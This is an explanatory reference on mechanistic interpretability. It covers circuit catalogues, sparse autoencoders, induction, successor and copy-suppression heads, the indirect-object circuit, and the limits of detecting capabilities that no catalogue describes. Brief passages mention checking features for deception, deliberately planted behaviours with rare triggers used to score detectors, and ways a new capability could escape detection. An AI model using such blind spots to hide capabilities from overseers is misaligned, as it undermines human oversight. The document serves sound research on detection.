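# Detecting unknown functional modules in neural networks beyond a catalogue of known circuits

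## What it means for a capability to be missing from a catalogue of circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, turning their learned numbers into procedures a person can follow. Much of their work consists of describing circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that causes a given behaviour. Induction heads, for example, continue a phrase that has already appeared in the text. A catalogue is the collection of circuits and labelled features that researchers have already described and that others can use as references.

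Anyone with a new model can check it against a catalogue, entry by entry. The most ambitious version is enumerative safety, which *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines as understanding every feature in a model and checking each for undesirable behaviour such as deception. Existing catalogues cover far less than every feature, so a large model may well have capabilities that no entry describes. Methods vary considerably in which of these they could find.

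### The parts of a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but we cannot tell from the output alone whether the model takes these steps or has memorised the sentence.

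A model of this kind takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that changes from layer to layer. Components read from the stream, compute something and add the result back in, which is why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats it as a shared communication channel. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token, "is", which initially holds no information about Dallas.

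An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their streams to the current token's stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on one token at a time, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, puts it through a simple nonlinear function and produces one number. The block then adds the neuron's output vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a given input, or the vector a larger component produces.

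Usually no single neuron stands for Texas, because most neurons are active for several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference. The unit of interest is therefore the feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input or of the computation. The feature for Texas would combine many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features.

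A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding such directions, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, slightly simplified, it takes an activation vector x and computes a = σ(W₁x + b₁), a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero. It then reconstructs x as x̂ = W₂a + b₂, where each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. The features are learned without anyone specifying them, and a person labels them afterwards by reading the texts on which they are active. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network with 30 million features, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the outputs of the MLP blocks. They found groups of features that they labelled "Dallas",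 "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Even a dictionary of that size can be incomplete. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), SAE features need not be an exhaustive list.

Lindsey and colleagues used these groups to draw a circuit in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that skips the middle step. At this stage the circuit was a hypothesis, because it described the transcoder's imitation of the model and not the model itself.

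To test such a hypothesis, researchers intervene on the model. Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. Lindsey and colleagues instead set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Activation patching means copying a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and observing the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model given "Rome is in" predicts "Italy", but it predicts "France" when an MLP activation from "Paris is in" replaces the original. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. They suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from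 a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction during a run to see how the output changes.

### Modules and the methods that look for them

A functional module is a set of a network's parts that work together on one kind of computation and that researchers can study partly apart from the rest. A circuit belongs to a given behaviour, but a module for, say, looking up which state a city is in could serve many. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a module can be a subspace rather than a group of whole neurons. A subspace is a set of directions that cuts across neurons, and other modules can use the same neurons.

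Template matching tests a model for structures that resemble entries in a catalogue. An entry can be as concrete as the diagonal line that an induction head's attention weights form when plotted. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this line as one of several signatures. For the Dallas prompt, template matching would start from a description of the city-to-state lookup and search the model for it.

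In template-free search, researchers look for organised structure without specifying its function in advance. The search might show that certain features belong together, leaving a person to work out that they concern geography. In baseline comparison, researchers look for differences from another model or from trusted data, again without specifying them in advance. If an earlier version of the model lacked the lookup, comparing the two versions could reveal the change without identifying it as a lookup.

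### Parts that fire together and parts that work together

Template-free methods often start from activity. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a module as a set of neurons that are densely active together on texts with a shared but unknown topic. Such a set is a concentration of activity, whereas a concentration of computation is a set of parts that change the output together. It is easy to build a case where a set is one but not the other.

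In a toy network with three units, A and B are both 1 when the prompt mentions Texas and 0 otherwise, while C is always 5. The network answers "Austin" if A + 0×B + C is greater than 5.5. Deleting B changes nothing, because its weight is zero. C's value is unrelated to Texas, but without C the sum never exceeds 1 and the network never answers "Austin". A method that groups units by joint activity would return A and B, even though the network computes its answer from A and C.

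Large models contain something very like unit C. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state are extremely large, and that their values hardly vary with the input. The largest is about 2,600, while the median activation is 0.2. Setting the four to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the four with their average values also did no harm, so the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value.

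The size of an activation doesn't show how much a model depends on it either. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test across more models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to about 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The researchers found no clear sign that would predict when zeroing would do harm.

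The same gap appears among SAE features. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for how well the words that activate it match the words its direction points to, and an output score, for how much amplifying it makes the model produce those words. One feature in a Gemma-2 model, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Another, for "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. In their sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, features rarely scored high on both. A label based on activating texts may be accurate and still predict little about what the feature does.

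An ablation that shows little effect also needs careful interpretation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that in image classifiers, a unit's preference for one class poorly predicted the damage from deleting it. A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), also reported little damage on average across all classes, but it reported severe damage for a few classes, which the averaging in the earlier experiments had hidden. This is a problem when the capability is unknown, because the experimenter does not know which inputs to score.

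Saha and colleagues adopt double dissociation from neuroscience as their standard of proof. Removing one set of parts must impair one function and spare another, and removing a different set must do the reverse. This is a good test of separate computation, but it requires two functions that somebody can already measure.

### Four ways for a capability to be absent

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whereas a behaviour is what it does under given conditions. This reference uses its own, non-standard division of the ways a capability can be missing from a catalogue into four. The function may be new, a known function may run on different parts, known parts may work in a new combination, or the capability may be inactive on every input tested.

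Planning rhymes in advance is an example of a function that researchers did not expect to find. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, choosing a fitting word only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Suppressing those features changed how the second line ended. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. Earlier work had found signs of planning in other models, so the function was not new to the field, but a search limited to improvisation circuits would have missed it.

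Different networks can perform a known function with different parts. Saha and colleagues trained two small recurrent networks on the same 11 cognitive tasks, using a different nonlinear function inside the units of each. In one network, removing selected units separated two of the tasks cleanly, with a double-dissociation score of 0.59. In the other, the same approach scored 0.00, but removing subspaces that mixed many units scored 0.47. A catalogue entry that listed the function's units in the first network would have no counterpart in the second, although both networks perform the tasks. This is solid causal evidence for small networks. For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues relied more on whether each subspace retrieved similar images or sentences, which is a weaker test.

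Known parts can form a combination that is missing from the catalogue. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained on a+b, ab, a² and b², and also on a(a+b). The last expression equals a² + ab, so a network could compute it by multiplying a by a sum or by adding a square to a product. A catalogue with entries for the four simpler expressions would contain the parts needed for both methods but describe neither method. In real language models, recognising a circuit's parts also tells us little about its task, because circuits for different tasks share many components. When Li and Subramani used one common method to extract circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56 per cent of the components that appeared in either.

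A capability that is inactive on every input tested produces no behaviour to explain. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the openly available OPT language models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70 per cent of the MLP neurons never activated. These neurons may be permanently dead, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, and researchers cannot tell which from the recorded activations alone. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to have a behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. This planted behaviour gives them a known answer against which to score detection methods.

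### What a fixed list can still report

Template matching in its simplest form is a classifier whose possible answers are the catalogue entries. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the formal version for image recognition, in which the classifier models the probability of a label given the input and given that the label belongs to the familiar set. The method assumes that the second condition is true, regardless of the input.

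Suppose a catalogue has three entries and a structure in a new model gets match scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A structure that resembles nothing in the catalogue might score −8, −9 and −10. It would get exactly the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both structures would get the first label with the same apparent confidence. More training on the same three entries does not add a label for structures outside the catalogue.

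The classifier can, however, return "unknown" instead of the best-fitting known class. Open set recognition is the branch of machine learning that studies such systems, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) reviews it. A threshold on the raw scores would separate the two structures above, but a threshold on the probabilities would not. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested probability thresholds on image classifiers and found that they helped only somewhat. In the circuit-tracing method of Lindsey and colleagues, error nodes provide a measure of poor fit, because they hold the part of the model's activations that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The researchers can measure the size of these nodes but cannot interpret them.

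A poor fit is weak evidence of an unknown capability, because poor fits are common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which gives little reason to think the rest involve unknown capabilities. A good fit can also mislead. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes consistent misses in anomaly detection to relying only on familiar features when the novelty lies in features the encoding never captured. If a dictionary has no direction for some property, two activations that differ only in that property may get the same encoding.

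This test works differently for each of the four kinds of absence. A new function may produce a poor fit, provided the measurements capture it at all. A known function carried out by different parts may also produce a poor fit, which is a false alarm if the aim is to find new functions. New combinations of known parts are harder to detect. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) reports that image classifiers have most trouble rejecting unknown classes that share many visual features with known ones. A circuit assembled entirely from catalogued parts plausibly poses the same problem, though the image results do not prove it. A classifier that works from activations cannot detect a capability that stays inactive, because it has nothing to fit.

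## Testing a model for circuits already described

To test a new model for a catalogued circuit, a researcher writes down what the circuit should do on a chosen input, then measures how closely each part of the model matches that behavior. Most of these tests concern attention heads, because a head's attention weights show which earlier tokens it reads from.

### The induction-head score

Suppose a prompt contains "lamp river seven" and, later, "lamp" again. At the second "lamp", an induction head predicts "river". This takes two attention layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, because "river" and the second "lamp" initially have no information in common. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the stream of the next one, so the stream at "river" records that "lamp" came before it. The induction head, in a later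 layer, uses that record to attend to "river" and raises the probability that "river" comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it must make that token more likely as the output (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can predict the second copy of the sequence only from the first, and not from general knowledge of English, which would let it complete "New" with "York".

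Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model a block of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same block again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The score for a head is

score = (1/50) × Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 50,

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight that the head puts on the token after the earlier occurrence. They average this over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always attends to the right token and nothing else scores 1.

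A head that spread its attention evenly would put 1/51 on each available token at the start of the second block and 1/100 at the end, for an average of about 0.014 over the 50 positions. A head that scores 0.6 puts more than 40 times as much attention on the right token. The right token is always 49 positions back, so a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token 50 positions back, would ideally score 0, as would a previous-token head, which attends one position back.

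The score has no natural cut-off. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 per cent of heads in each model, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. A relative cut-off selects some heads from any model, even one with no induction heads, so the comparison with 0.014 is still necessary.

The score also measures only the first half of the definition, prefix matching, and leaves out copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this omission by citing an earlier pruning experiment, in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. This suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying separates induction heads from other heads less cleanly than prefix matching does. But prefix matching only shows where a head attends, and researchers still need an ablation to find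 out what the model uses the head for.

Such ablations have given conflicting results. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed high-scoring heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and found that performance fell by up to 20 per cent on tasks the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. Removing random heads generally did much less damage. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of this kind of damage to a different type of head, the function-vector (FV) head, which carries a compact encoding of the task the examples demonstrate. To find FV heads, they average a head's output over prompts for one task, insert that average into prompts whose example answers they have shuffled, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

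Because some heads score high on both tests, the better-controlled comparison removes induction heads but keeps the top FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt did this in 12 models. In those above one billion parameters, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. The induction-head test still finds heads that do induction, but the account of what those heads are for has changed, and a catalogue can easily become outdated in this respect. *Zoo of Known Circuits*, a reference list of mechanisms, still has an entry stating that ablating induction heads eliminates in-context learning.

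Templates can also come from neuroscience. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses repeated random tokens partly because they resemble free-recall experiments, in which people see a sequence of random words and then try to remember them. It compares each head's attention with the pattern of an ideal induction head. The parallel with human memory gives researchers another reason to look for this function, but the measurement is essentially the same induction-head score.

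### Successor heads and copy suppression

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, test for it from the weights, without running the model on any text. They compute

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E),

reading from right to left. W_E turns a token into a vector and MLP₀ is the first MLP block. W_OV gives what the head would write if it attended to that token alone, and W_U converts the result into a score for every possible next token. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than every other day. Gould and colleagues run this on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, and call a head a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

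A test for succession can label a head correctly but miss its other functions. Gould and colleagues looked for places in ordinary text where the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the improvement. The head also helped to complete acronyms and to predict items further along in a sequence, and 28.7 per cent of the improvement fitted none of the categories the researchers had defined.

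In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict because it has already appeared in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love". Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identify two signs of this in the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, when the model is about to predict a token, the head's strongest match is with that same token.

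They then asked how much of the head's work these two signs explain. They deleted everything the head does apart from copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share explained is

1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(head's effect removed).

If removing the head's effect moved the predictions by 0.10, and keeping only copy suppression left them 0.02 away from the original predictions, copy suppression would explain 80 per cent of the head's effect. The measured figure on web text was 76.9 per cent. In 2023 McDougall and colleagues believed this was the most complete account of any component in a language model, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the effect of one head in a small model unexplained.

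Earlier researchers had given heads of this type other names. Some called them "negative name movers", because on one task they made the model less likely to predict the correct name, and others called them "anti-induction heads". Each name described what the heads did on the inputs its discoverers happened to use. McDougall and colleagues explain both behaviours as copy suppression.

### The indirect-object circuit

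Some entries describe a chain of heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper proposes that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the remaining one.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to turn the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The other groups include previous-token heads, which supply the induction heads, and backup heads, which take over when a researcher removes the name movers. Because of such backups, ablating an important head can make it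 look unnecessary.

To look for this circuit in another model, a researcher works backwards from the answer. They first find the heads that most affect the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John", and test whether each one copies names. They then find the heads that most affect those name movers, and so on. The search uses path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change reaches only selected later parts of the model. Matching the whole circuit is more demanding than scoring single heads because the parts must also affect one another in the right order.

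### Recurrence across training, scale and prompts

Catalogue entries would be of little use if each new model had its own circuits. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined this by tracing circuits in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from 154 points in training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion.

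The individual heads did not always keep the same function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, 5.9, weakened while head 11.0 took over more of its function. The IOI algorithm persisted through these changes. At each step of the circuit, heads of the expected types generally accounted for more than half of the measured effect, and for more than 70 per cent at the final step.

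An entry should therefore describe what a head does and omit its location. Reported locations are unreliable even for a single model. *Zoo of Known Circuits* places the induction heads of GPT-2 Small in layers 1 and 2, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* found heads 5.5 and 6.9 among the five with the highest induction scores. Roles can also differ between models. Copy-suppression heads worked against the correct answer in the original IOI circuit, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong name.

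Recurrence across prompts is harder to interpret. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the IOI prompt, so that both names appeared twice. An algorithm that discards every duplicated name should fail on this prompt, yet GPT-2 Small still ranked "Mary" above the other name about 89 per cent of the time. A second variant mentioned Mary three times. The new circuits extracted for the two variants contained every component of the original circuit, and their connections overlapped with the original's by 92 and 85 per cent respectively.

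That looks like strong evidence that the catalogue entry carries over. But Nainani and colleagues also ran the original circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, and measured how strongly it favoured the right name:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

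A faithful explanation would have a ratio near 1. On the altered prompts, the circuit did better than the full model. The researchers traced this to the ablation, which had cut off every route by which the correct name could reach the duplicate-detecting heads. Those heads received only the second "John", so they always suppressed the name they were supposed to, an advantage the full model doesn't have. All the parts can therefore match even when the account of how the model gets its answer is wrong.

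Most of this work, including the more recent tests, is on small models. Yin and Steinhardt test models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the tests above is InternLM2-20B, from the 2024 ablation study. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a wider range of algorithms. It is reasonable to guess that the simple heads already catalogued also appear in the largest current models, but the same guess is much weaker for whole circuits.

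### Two general roles in place of many specific ones

Names such as "S-inhibition head" apply to one task. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with two roles that should apply to any task. A passthrough node moves information along with little change, and a functional node transforms it. A node here is an attention head or a single MLP neuron.

To tell the roles apart, Zheng and colleagues compare how similar the tokens are to one another before and after the node. Let X be the node's input, with one vector per token, and Y its output. Sim(X) is a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of different tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is

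FI(X, Y) = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With only two tokens this is easy to work out. If their similarity is 0.8 going in and 0.8 coming out, the score is 0 and the node looks like a passthrough. If it comes out at 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the node looks functional.

The method learns three numbers for each node, roughly the probabilities that it is unimportant, passthrough or functional. Training alternates between two steps. The first looks for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's output and gives the correct answer, and the second uses the similarity score to assign roles. Zheng and colleagues tested it on IOI and on predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. They then removed the nodes each method had selected and measured how far accuracy fell. Activation patching was generally the strongest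 of the existing methods they compared:

| Model and task | S³martCirc: fall in accuracy (nodes) | Activation patching: fall in accuracy (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, acronyms | 97.5% (60) | 54.7% (35) |
| GPT-2, IOI | 96.0% (76) | 70.7% (39) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, acronyms | 57.3% (47) | no circuit found |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 69.0% (35) | 59.2% (13) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronyms | 100% (12) | 100% (32) |
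| Qwen 3 1.7B, IOI | 100% (16) | 33.0% (12) |

The Qwen results are impressive for such small circuits, although there was time for only one run of activation patching on that model. On GPT-2, S³martCirc removed roughly twice as many nodes as activation patching, which makes the comparison less clear, and on Llama's IOI task both methods varied by about 42 points across three runs. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the selected nodes are specific to the task, because accuracy would fall just as far if the model needed them for any text, as it does the massive activations described earlier. S³martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the acronym circuit that researchers had already worked out by hand in GPT-2.

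The two roles omit much of what a node does. Name movers promote a name and negative name movers suppress one, yet Zheng and colleagues class both as functional. The similarity score can also miss a real computation. If a model stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, a head could compute "tomorrow" by rotating every point one seventh of the way round. The angles between the days would not change, so the head would score 0 and look like a passthrough. A single neuron outputs one number per token, and scaling that number to unit length leaves only its sign. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are coarse and that the same node may get a different label on another task. A researcher who found an unfamiliar functional node would still have to find out what it changes.

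### What matching returns when the entry is missing

These tests score each catalogue entry separately, so a head can fail all of them, whereas the classifier described earlier had to choose one entry. Failing them all is the usual result, since Yin and Steinhardt describe a long tail of heads that score low on both induction and FV tests. If a model had a head with a wholly new function, it would probably be in that tail, among many others that the catalogue also fails to describe.

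A module missing from the catalogue might instead be given the wrong name. Suppose a catalogue included induction heads but not function vector (FV) heads. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top FV heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile. If only heads in the top 2 per cent counted as induction heads, few of these FV heads would qualify, and in seven of the 12 models none would. A cut-off at the top 10 per cent would include many of them. The researcher would then have found the heads that matter most for learning from examples but labelled them with a simpler function. Some FV heads also began as induction heads and changed later in training, so a label that was right for an early copy of a model could be wrong for the finished one.

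Matching works better when different components perform a known function. The random-token test does not depend on which head performs the function, so it would still detect one that moved from one head to another, as happened in Pythia. It would miss the same function in an MLP block, which has no attention weights to score. Catalogues are also less useful for MLPs. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers understand the general behaviour of MLPs poorly compared with that of the attention heads they study.

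If a model combined known parts in a new way, the tests would correctly identify the parts but would not detect that the combination was new. The altered IOI prompts come close to this case, since all the familiar heads were present and most kept their usual functions. Only comparing the isolated circuit with the full model showed that the explanation was incomplete.

The last case is a capability that stays inactive during testing. The random-token test would miss it unless random tokens happened to trigger it. The tests for successor heads and copy suppression use the model's weights, so they could detect a head that no available text activates, but only if it increments tokens or suppresses copies.

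### The unexplained share as an alarm

The part of a behaviour that known circuits don't explain may be more informative than the part they do. If known circuits normally explain most of a behaviour and then suddenly explain much less, something unfamiliar may have taken over. Tigges and colleagues used a measure of this kind to check that the IOI algorithm stayed the same during training. They divided the summed absolute effects of the heads they could classify by the total for all heads, and expected the ratio to drop if unclassified heads began to contribute more.

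Suppose the classified heads have effects that sum to 7 and the others to 3, giving a ratio of 0.7. If a new head appears with an effect of 4, the ratio falls to 7/14, or 0.5. The researcher then knows that something has changed and roughly where to look, without having described the new head in advance. This reveals more than any single matching test can, and it needs only a series of saved models.

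A low ratio in a single model means much less. Ratios between 0.5 and 0.7 were ordinary in Pythia, and even the well-studied head 10.7 has about 23 per cent of its effect unexplained. Without an earlier copy of the model or a similar model for comparison, nobody can tell which unexplained effects are unusual.

False alarms are also likely. Tigges and colleagues counted a name mover or copy-suppression head as classified only if it scored above 10 per cent on the relevant test, and they found that larger models spread the same role over more heads. If a function were spread over so many heads that each fell below the threshold, the ratio would drop even though nothing new had appeared. The test could also miss a function, because a classified head may have a second one. For example, the successor head that completes acronyms would count as explained whichever function it was performing.

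The main limitation is that the ratio is specific to one task. Tigges and colleagues measured effects on the choice between two names, so a new capability, such as writing malicious code, could develop elsewhere in the network without changing the ratio. The ratio can therefore help detect unexpected mechanisms only for a behaviour that someone is already measuring.

### Automated discovery starts from a task

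Researchers can add entries to a catalogue faster by automating the search for circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 algorithms for this search. Eleven of them need pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. For IOI, a pair might be the original sentence and a copy in which Mary gives the drink, which changes the right answer to "John".

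Edge attribution patching, one of the faster methods, gives every connection from a component u to a component v the score

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v.

Here x_u is the output of u on the first prompt and x′_u is its output on the second. L measures performance on the task, such as the gap between the scores for the two names. The derivative ∂L/∂x_v is the rate at which L changes with the input to v. If u outputs 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the derivative is 0.4, the connection scores 0.8. The method keeps the connections with the largest scores. It can score them all in one forward and one backward pass through the model. ACDC, a slower method, removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes L too much.

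This procedure looks only for the circuit behind a task that someone has chosen. It needs two contrasting prompts to compute x_u − x′_u and a task to define L. The two remaining algorithms in CircuitKIT, IBCircuit and CD-T, don't need the second prompt, but they still explain the model's behaviour on inputs that someone supplied. S³martCirc also depends on a task, because its training uses the correct answers. When Zheng and colleagues removed those answers, its results on IOI got sharply worse. *Zoo of Known Circuits* likewise begins its instructions for finding a new circuit with "Pick a narrow behavior".

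Automation lets researchers examine a wider range of behaviours. Seth and colleagues say that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because prompt pairs take work to write. CircuitKIT can build the pairs from a user's own data, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers. A laboratory could run it on hundreds of behaviours, but it would still need to check each resulting circuit, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

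Researchers who choose a task to study can still find a mechanism they did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues examined how a model writes rhyming couplets, expecting improvisation, and found planning. But they first had to think of examining how the model writes poems. Researchers cannot write a prompt pair or define a correct answer to score for a capability that nobody suspects.

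## Whether a circuit's structure identifies its function

Comparing a new model's circuits with a catalogue assumes that circuits with the same structure do the same job and that circuits with different structures do different jobs. Experiments from 2026 revealed exceptions to both assumptions.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether the model fails without it and whether the circuit can do the task alone. Li and Subramani add that a circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on every example of the task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

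They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, contains the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

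reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all examples.

If an example's circuit has 24 parts and S contains 21 of them, reuse for that example is 21/24, or 87.5 per cent.

Removing any large set of parts harms a model, so the measure of necessity includes a control, a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as S:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the full model.

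If a model scores 90 per cent normally, 72 per cent without the random set and 27 per cent without S, the necessity of S is (72 − 27)/90, or 0.5.

The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is missing, minus the average fall when each of the other five tasks' circuits is missing. If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is missing and an average of 55 when one of the others is missing, the gap is 5 points.

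Li and Subramani extracted the circuits with two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part matters without removing the parts one by one. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two contrasting prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important part. RelP (relevance patching) computes the gradient by modified rules, for example by treating attention weights as constants. They then repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the parts:

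| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur reliably across examples, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits, by contrast, are fairly specific to their task, but very few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Replacing the removed parts with their average values instead of zero gave much the same results.

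### One circuit for unrelated tasks

Specificity is low because the circuits for different tasks overlap. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares on average 26 parts with another task's circuit, while 31 parts appear only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other. This gives an index of 26/(26 + 31 + 32), or about 0.29. Across all five models, the average for two different tasks under EAP-IG is 0.56, which is the 56 per cent overlap mentioned earlier.

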